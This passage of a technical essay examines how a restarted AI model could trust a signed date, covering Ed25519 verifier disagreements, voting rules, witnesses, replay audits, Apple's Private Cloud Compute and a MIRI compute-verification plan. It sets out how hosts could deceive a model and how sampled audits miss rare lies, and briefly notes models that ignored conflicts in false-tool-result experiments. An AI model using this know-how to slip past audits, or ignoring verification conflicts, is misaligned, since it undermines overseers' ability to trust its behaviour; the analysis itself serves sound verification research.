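The curve has $8L$ points, and the multiples of $B$ make up only $L$ of them. Among the points are eight that become the zero point, the one that changes nothing when added, if one multiplies them by 8. A dishonest signer can pick one of these other than the zero point itself, call it $T$, and publish $R = [r]B + T$ instead of $[r]B$. If the signer computes $k$ and $S$ in the usual way, then

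$$R + [k]A - [S]B = T.$$

The short test rejects this signature because the two sides differ by $T$, but the long test accepts it because $[8]T$ is zero. The number 8 is the curve's *cofactor*, so cryptographers call the long test cofactored and the short one cofactorless.

Chalkias, Garillot and Nikolaenko (2020), in *Taming the many EdDSAs*, designed a set of unusual signatures to expose differences between implementations and found that most of the popular libraries they tried don't follow the latest recommendations. Their results are in Novi Financial's public repository *ed25519-speccheck*, which covers 12 signatures and 17 implementations. All 17 implementations agreed on only two of the signatures.

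| Kind of signature | Implementations that accept it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| $A$ and $R$ both among the eight special points | 14 |
| Passes the cofactored test but fails the cofactorless one | 1 |
| $S$ slightly above the permitted range | 5 |
| $S$ far above the permitted range | 3 |
| $R$ and $A$ each contain a special point, but both tests pass | 17 |

Only Zebra, an implementation belonging to the cryptocurrency Zcash, accepted the signature in the second row. The repository has been closed to changes since February 2024, so some libraries may behave differently today.

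Even a single library can give different results for the same signature. Some programs save time by checking many signatures at once, adding up their equations with random multipliers. Cinal and Sobolewski (2025), in *On cofactored verification of EdDSA signatures*, explain that the special points can cancel out by chance in such a batch. A signature that fails alone may therefore pass in a batch, or pass once and fail the next time. In a Tor Project issue, *Potential consensus divergence from Ed25519 edge cases*, someone who had tested various implementations on 196 unusual cases reported wide differences and noted that Tor's software appeared to contain four routines for checking Ed25519 signatures.

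Cinal and Sobolewski think that people have misread RFC 8032. The standard tells implementers to check the cofactored equation and adds that it's "sufficient, but not required, to instead check" the cofactorless one. They take this to mean that a program may accept a signature that passes the cofactorless check, but must try the cofactored check before rejecting one that fails. On their reading, most libraries break the standard. They also found that OpenSSL and Cloudflare's library CIRCL use the cofactorless check for Ed25519 and, through an undocumented shortcut, the cofactored check for the related scheme Ed448.

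This matters less for the running example. A signature that the time service made in the prescribed way passes both tests, and nobody can add a special point to $R$ and still produce a matching $S$ without the service's private key. An outsider can add $L$ to the $S$ of a genuine signature, and five of the implementations accept the result, but the message and its date stay the same. So if the service is honest and three verifiers disagree about the signature it sent, somebody has altered the signature or at least one path is faulty.

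A dishonest time service could deliberately sign dates that half of the world's verifiers accept and the other half reject, then blame the verifiers. Whoever sets up the paths can prevent this by choosing one exact set of rules in advance. ZIP 215, a specification that Zcash adopted, defines how to handle every unusual case and makes single and batch checks agree. The Rust library *ed25519_consensus* implements it. Even two copies of the same library can evidently differ. According to the documentation for *ed25519_consensus*, an early attempt to reproduce Zcash's existing rules failed because the programmers had matched the wrong build configuration of the libsodium library.

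### All, a majority, or any one

Using several paths requires a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose each of three independent paths accepts a false date with probability $q = 10\%$ and rejects a genuine one with probability $r = 5\%$.

| Rule for believing the date | False date accepted | The same with a shared step ($c$ = 5%) | Genuine date rejected | Paths an attacker needs to deceive | Paths an attacker needs to block |
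|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three say "valid" | 0.1% | 5.1% | 14.3% | 3 | 1 |
| At least two say "valid" | 2.8% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 2 | 2 |
| At least one says "valid" | 27.1% | 30.7% | 0.01% | 1 | 3 |

If the rule requires $m$ of $k$ paths to return "valid", an attacker has to corrupt $m$ paths to get a false date accepted and $k - m + 1$ to get a genuine one rejected. The two numbers add up to $k + 1$, so with a fixed number of paths, raising one lowers the other by the same amount.

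Whether to require full agreement or only a majority depends on what happens after a rejection. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish state railways signalling system around Gothenburg in which two programs did the same calculation and the signals turned red if the results differed. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap control system disconnected after a lasting disagreement, and the crew could still fly safely without it. Both systems require full agreement because stopping is safe. A majority vote would be better for an aircraft that needs a steering command at every moment.

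A model that rejects a date can usually continue without one, since it has no date after the restart anyway. Requiring all three paths to return "valid" is therefore suitable unless the model has urgent work that depends on the date. However, a single broken supplier can then block every date indefinitely. If the software passes on the three verdicts separately, an honest operator can see from "valid, valid, invalid" which supplier to investigate, which a single "invalid" wouldn't show.

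Requiring only one of several verifiers to approve is a poor rule for security, but people use it without noticing. An application follows this rule if it calls a second verifier whenever the first one rejects, and accepts the date if the second approves.

### Different libraries, manufacturers, operators and countries

The simplest way to separate paths is to avoid using the same thing twice.

| What differs between the paths | What this guards against | What the paths may still share | Where the separation ends |
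|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries | A coding error in one library | Copied code, or the same misreading of RFC 8032 | In the host's software that collects the verdicts |
| Hardware manufacturers | A flaw or a leaked key at one manufacturer | An owner who can open all the machines | In the host's software that collects the verdicts |
| Operators | One hacked or dishonest supplier | A cloud provider or a parent company | Where their answers reach the host |
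| Countries | A court order or secret demand in one country | An operator with offices in several of them | Where their answers reach the host |

Verification libraries with different names can run the same code. In Novi Financial's results, seven of the 17 implementations agreed with one another on all 12 signatures. Those seven include OpenSSL and the Python library PyCA, which calls OpenSSL to verify signatures, so a host that consults both has only one verification path. Using machines from different manufacturers also gives less protection than it appears to when the host owns the machines, because several of the memory-bus attacks of 2025 and 2026 work on both Intel and AMD hardware.

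All four kinds of separation protect an honest host against its suppliers, which also benefits the model. They don't protect the model against a dishonest host, which can write three "valid" verdicts into the model's context as easily as one and attribute them to three companies in three countries.

### Several signers and witnesses

Roughtime clients query at least three servers, and a model could do the same if its developer had trained three public keys into it. Alternatively, several organisations can share one key through a *threshold signature* scheme, in which any $m$ of $n$ members can produce a signature together but fewer can't. The result can look like an ordinary Ed25519 signature, so the model only has to memorise one public key and the verifier only has to check one equation. Either way, several parties would have to lie about the date instead of one. But this protection fails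 if the model relies on a single verifier and that verifier is hacked, because it can report that all the signatures are valid.

*Witnesses* protect a public log, such as the time service's chain of statements, from an operator who shows different people different versions. A witness is an organisation independent of the operator that remembers the last state of the log it signed. When the operator publishes a new state, the witness asks for proof that it extends the old one before signing it. People who use the log accept a state only if at least $m$ of the $n$ witnesses have signed it.

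To maintain two contradictory versions, a dishonest operator needs $m$ signatures on each. An honest witness signs only one of them, while a dishonest one may sign both. With $f$ dishonest witnesses there are at most $2f + (n - f)$ signatures to distribute, so the operator needs

$$f \geq 2m - n.$$

If five of seven witnesses must sign a version, an operator needs at least three dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting versions accepted. If only three must sign, the operator needs none, because it can show each version to a different group of honest witnesses. The number required therefore has to be more than half of the witnesses.

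Witnesses of this kind check that the log is consistent but may not check the date. They could also compare each new statement with their own clocks and refuse to sign if the time is off by more than a minute, which would make them additional signers. The model would still need a nonce to guard against replays. Checking five witnesses' signatures takes about 15,000 multiplications, so the model would have to use a tool, and all five checks would again depend on the same verifier.

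Witnesses make it riskier for a dishonest host to lie to other people. If the host shows an auditor a statement that contradicts the witnessed log, the auditor can prove the contradiction to anyone. The model can't do this because it depends on the host to deliver its messages.

### Re-execution by another party

Someone outside the host can also repeat the signature checks afterwards, which is easy because they involve no randomness and every correct program that follows the same rules gives the same answer. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system for recording what AI agents do, whose basic version uses Ed25519 and takes 97 microseconds per verification. At that speed, an auditor could repeat a million logged checks in under two minutes and find every false "valid" in the log.

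A host that gives its model a false date may keep a log showing the genuine one. To catch this, the auditor has to re-run the model on the logged context, with the logged random numbers, and compare the output with what users received. If the model originally read a different date, the two may not match. Zhou proposes this kind of replay as a software substitute for trusted hardware. But repeated runs of the same model don't always produce identical text, and Zhou found that this consistency varied by a factor of 5.8 across nine models from seven providers. An auditor of a less consistent model has to tolerate larger differences and could therefore miss a small lie.

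Re-running a large model is expensive, so the auditor would probably check a random sample. If the host cheats in a share $\varepsilon$ of conversations and every check of a dishonest conversation exposes it, the host passes $n$ checks with probability $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. If its chance of passing is at least $\alpha$, then

$$\varepsilon \leq 1 - \alpha^{1/n},$$

which is the bound that Zhou gives. A host that has at least a 5% chance of passing 100 checks cheats in at most 3% of conversations. This is useful against a host that saves money by secretly running a cheaper model all the time. A host that lies about the date in one conversation out of 10,000 has a 99% chance of passing.

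Re-execution by an independent party gives the auditor a verification path that doesn't depend on the host's verifier or serving software. It depends on the host only for the log, and users who keep copies of the model's answers can check part of the log. The auditor's findings arrive after the model has acted on the date. They can reach the model only as text the host puts into its context or as training data for a later version.

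## How can the three remedies be combined?

Each of the three remedies has a weakness that another can reduce. Attestation identifies the code that ran but doesn't show that the code is free of vulnerabilities or backdoors, as *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out. An audit shows what the code does, but the host may run different code. Separate verification paths limit the damage when auditors miss a mistake or somebody extracts a hardware key, though they help little if every path runs the same faulty library.

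Somebody also has to act on the results. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* says that attestations logged "in a place nobody checks" do nothing for a system's security.

Apple already runs a service that combines attestation with published software and outside inspection. A working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, proposes adding physical monitoring and repeated computation, but so far this is only a plan.

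### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's phones and computers send AI requests that are too complex for the device to a service called Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024. The purpose is privacy. Apple wants to show users that nobody else, including its own staff, can read their requests. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the procedure:

1. Apple enters the measurement of every software release in a public transparency log.
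2. The user's phone asks for servers, and Apple's system proposes a small group that is ready to process the request.
3. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its attested measurement with the log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed these checks can read it.

Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if an update replaces it. A phone may therefore rely on a release for almost three months before outsiders can examine it, although Apple can't remove the entry unnoticed in the meantime. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers run and modify the server software on a Mac, and offers up to $1,000,000 for the most serious flaws. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* described a serious flaw in the software that sets up the servers. A researcher had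 found it with these tools, and Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. A server with this flaw would still have passed attestation, because the flaw was in the approved software.

Apple also tries to protect the hardware. It takes high-resolution images of the components before it seals each server, and several of its teams check the server again in the data centre while an outside observer watches. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, so an attacker who controls one server can't easily direct a particular person's requests to it. A relay would also help against a dishonest supplier of signature checks, because a supplier that can't tell who is asking has to lie to many customers to deceive one. It wouldn't protect a model from its host, because the host always knows which model it is running.

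In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it uses Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and a Google security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the attestation of any component that could leak user data relies on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple also keeps a public-style, append-only ledger of the hardware. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) concludes that an attacker who compromises only Intel, Nvidia or Google can't break the chain of checks. But Apple still approves all the server software and writes the phone software that checks it, so Apple could deceive its users on its own, though it would risk being discovered.

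The flyingpenguin post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that Apple offers no reproducible build, so outsiders cannot confirm that the published source code matches the program on its servers. This is a fair objection to relying on the source code, but researchers can still examine the published binaries, which takes more work. The same post cites an audit of Meta's similar system for WhatsApp, in which the security firm Trail of Bits rated eight findings "high". As the post describes them, all eight were ways to pass attestation with an incomplete measurement.

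In Apple's design, the user's phone does the cryptography to check the server that runs the language model. The design isn't meant to prove anything to the model. For that, the model would need something like the phone, a processor that the host doesn't control. After checking the server, the phone could include today's date in its encrypted request, and nobody between the phone and the server could change the request. But the model can't distinguish this request from one that a host wrote and gave to another copy of the model.

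The nearest substitute for the phone is software running alongside the model. ConductAtlas's copy of the contents list for Apple's updated security guide mentions servers that check other servers' attestations "on behalf of a user's device". Software alongside a model could check the enclaves of the model's tools in the same way, provided that someone outside has checked that software first.

### MIRI's plan for rival states

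Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that two rival states have agreed to limit what they do with AI. One state owns the computers, which makes it the host, and the other wants evidence that the host keeps the agreement. Neither trusts the other's chips, and Cankaya doesn't expect them to trust commercial enclaves either. The plan works like this:

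1. Small devices called *network taps* copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers, then hash it and sign the hashes. Only the signed hashes leave the building. They serve as *commitments*, because the host can't later produce different data with the same hashes.
2. The inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random, at any later time. The host must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers in its own building.
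3. At least three separate systems, with different hardware, software and supply chains, check the data against the hashes and repeat the model's calculation. The host trusts one system, the inspecting state another, and a third party the last.
4. The systems compare their results and release a short answer only if they agree.

Guards, cameras and sensors watch the perimeter, the cabling, and everyone who enters the building. Both sides can inspect the optical fibres that carry the results, which is easier than inspecting a chip.

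The commitments make it harder to falsify a log, because the host can't change a hash that the inspecting state already has. The inspecting state also records when each hash arrived, so it could later show that a model read a 2024 date in October 2026. If the host adds the date inside the monitored group of servers, the date never passes through the taps, and only the repeated calculation might expose the change.

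Zhou found that repeated runs often differ. But Cankaya argues that a run can be repeated exactly if the host records the weights, the type of hardware, the software versions, how it divided the work among processors, and how many requests it processed together.

In this plan, the taps and the three systems do the cryptography. Each state relies on a system it trusts, and Cankaya advises against trusting any processor that the relying party didn't make domestically. A model has no factory to make processors and no computer of its own to put in the building. An independent organisation could own one of the three systems and act for the model, but the host would still control how the organisation's findings reached the model's context.

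### An arrangement for the restarted model

The host in the running example can use the parts of these designs that don't require the model to own a computer. Suppose the host wants its model to have good reason to believe a date after a pause.

1. Before training the model, the developer publishes a full description of the practice. It names three time services and their public keys, three operators who check signatures, and the organisations that inspect the system. The training data include this description and whatever the public writes about it.
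2. Auditors examine the source code of the verifiers and the serving program. Several organisations then build the programs reproducibly and enter the hashes in a transparency log.
3. When the host restarts the model, it loads the weights and the serving program into an enclave in a data centre that it doesn't own. The program draws a nonce from the processor and sends it to the three time services. Each service signs the current time together with the nonce.
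4. The serving program checks the attestations of the three operators' enclaves and sends each operator all three statements. Each verifier checks the three signatures and the nonce.
5. The serving program writes the nine verdicts into the context unedited, with the names of the service and the operator. If an operator doesn't reply, it writes "no answer".
6. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement of the serving program, a hash of the text it wrote and a serial number. Outsiders check the reports and publish their results, including any gaps in the numbering.

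The serving program contains the time services' public keys, so its measurement covers them and the host can't replace them unnoticed. The outsiders in step 6 should be independent of the data centre's owner. Intel, for example, offers to check attestations from Google's cloud as a separate party, though it also makes the processors it would be checking.

The serving program could check the three signatures itself in under a millisecond. The separate operators in step 4 protect mainly against an error in one verification library, so a host with little money could leave them out. The host should keep the enclave around the serving program, because all nine verdicts pass through that program. In the earlier example, three paths and a 5% chance of a corrupt shared step gave a 5.1% risk of deception. If the enclave and the inspections cut the 5% to 1%, the risk falls to 1.1%. One party can still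 deceive the model by breaking the enclave, but that is harder than typing a false "valid" verdict.

### Costs and delays

The audits take the most human work. NCC Group (2025) spent 85 person-days on Google's Private AI Compute, a service similar to Apple's: 21 on the overall design, 20 on cryptography and attestation, and 44 on selected components. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google announced in September 2026 that the service would gain a lasting memory. Google also published an updated technical description, a public record of the service's server software, and audit results. Auditors would have to recheck any part that such a change affects.

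Judging by the Proof-of-Guardrail and Omega measurements, attestation would add less than half a minute to a restart, but adding a log entry can take longer. Apple allows the logs that record website certificates up to 24 hours to include a new entry and requires them to be available 99% of the time, which permits about seven hours of downtime a month. The host should therefore register new software at least a day before using it.

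Cankaya's plan would cost more because it needs new equipment in the data centre. Nobody has built this equipment, but Cankaya's targets are for it to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install.

Succinct proofs could eventually replace the isolated computers. One published method takes 803 seconds per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya calculates that, with this method, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If checking a dishonest conversation always exposes it, 11,000 random checks have a 67% chance of catching a host that lies in one conversation out of 10,000, compared with 1% for 100 checks. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same number of proofs, if the method scales as its designers measured.

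### What each adversary can still do

| Adversary | Blocked | Costlier or easier to detect | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who only writes messages | Forged signatures, substituted keys, old statements | Fake verdicts in a message, if the serving program labels all messages as user text | Persuading the model to ignore a verdict |
| Compromised verification tool | A false "valid" from one or two operators | A false "valid" from all three, repeated refusals by one | An error that all three libraries share, refusals that delay the date |
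| Dishonest host | Editing verdicts, choosing the nonce or rewinding, while the enclave holds | Breaking into the enclave, skipping the practice on a service that outsiders inspect | Running an unencrypted copy elsewhere with nine invented verdicts |
| Developer who controls the weights | Nothing | Approving altered software, which leaves a log entry, or publishing false documentation | Training the model to accept any verdict |

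The arrangement works well against the first two adversaries, but the third can bypass it completely by running another copy of the model. Releasing the weights' decryption key only to approved enclaves, as described earlier, would reduce the number of hosts that could do this.

Inspections may still deter a host that could cheat. Cankaya uses the idea of a *covert adversary*, who cheats only if nobody is likely to notice. Such an adversary has reason not to cheat when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If outsiders detect 3% of lies and a company loses 100 times as much from exposure as it gains from a lie, the expected loss is three times the gain. Inspections would hardly deter a thief with stolen weights, who has no reputation to lose and may be impossible to find.

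### Conflicting or missing verdicts

Cankaya's plan has separate rules for three kinds of failure. If the host can't supply data that match a hash, it fails the inspection. If the repeated calculation gives a different output, the parties investigate. If the three systems disagree, they release nothing and the parties investigate. The first rule is strict because the host promised to keep the data. A model needs a milder rule for "no answer", because the host, an operator or a broken cable could be responsible.

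| What the model reads | Possible cause | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nine "valid" verdicts and matching times | An honest restart or a complete fake | Use the date for ordinary work |
| One operator rejects what the others accept | A fault or an attack at that operator | Ask for a new check with a new nonce, then report the conflict |
| All operators reject one service's statement | An altered statement or a faulty time service | Same |
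| All signatures are valid but the times differ | A wrong clock or a dishonest time service | Treat the middle time as provisional |
| One or more verdicts are missing | A failed connection or a deliberate block | Treat the date as unconfirmed and ask for a new check |
| No verdicts at all | A host that doesn't follow the practice, or a general failure | Work without a confirmed date and tell the user |

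The middle time is a reasonable choice because, even if one of the three services is wrong, it equals or falls between the times from the other two.

A missing verdict should never count as "valid". Otherwise an attacker who can't corrupt a strict verifier could cut the connection to it. It shouldn't count as proof of deception either, because anyone able to interrupt a connection could then make the model distrust an honest host. Cankaya similarly points out that a failed check can come from cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the checking software. The parties should therefore find out in advance how often harmless errors occur and agree on how to investigate them.

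Asking for a new check reduces false alarms. With the error rates used earlier, a rule that requires all three operators to approve rejects 14.3% of genuine dates. If the model may request one more check and the errors are independent, the rule rejects only about 2%. An attacker also gets a second attempt, which raises the risk from the operators from about 0.1% to 0.2%. More attempts would raise it again, so the published practice should set a limit.

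The model may also overlook a conflict, or notice it and continue anyway, as models did in the experiments with false tool results. The serving program can guard against this by refusing certain tool calls, such as those that delete records or send payments, until the date is confirmed. This follows the Trusted Computing Group's advice that whoever checks an attestation should grant or withhold something based on the result. Refusing these calls protects users of an honest host even if the model handles the conflict badly.

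### The cost of a wrong decision

If the model accepts a false date, the damage depends on the task. It may put the wrong date on a letter, which somebody can correct. With a date that is too early, the model may accept an expired certificate, and with one that is too late, it may delete records that a company must legally keep for another year.

A wrong refusal usually does less harm, because the model can ask a person for the date, or postpone one step and do the rest of its work. But a refusal can be quite harmful when a deadline is close, and a model that refuses after every restart is of little use to an honest host.

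Let $p$ be the model's belief that the date is genuine, $C_a$ the cost of acting on a false date, and $C_r$ the cost of refusing a genuine one. Accepting has the lower expected cost if $(1 - p)\,C_a < p\,C_r$, which means

$$p > \frac{C_a}{C_a + C_r}.$$

If a wrong acceptance and a wrong refusal are equally harmful, the model should accept the date when it assigns a probability above 50% that the date is correct. If a wrong acceptance is 1,000 times as harmful, that probability should be above 99.9%.

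Starting from even odds, a 5.1% risk of deception leaves a probability of about 95% that the date is correct. That is enough for tasks where wrongly accepting the date does up to about 20 times as much harm as wrongly refusing it. Reducing the risk to 1.1% raises this limit to about 90 times. The same date can therefore be reliable enough for a letter but not for deleting records. Before an irreversible step, the model should ask a person to confirm the date, ideally someone who can check a calendar and the published inspection results on their own computer.
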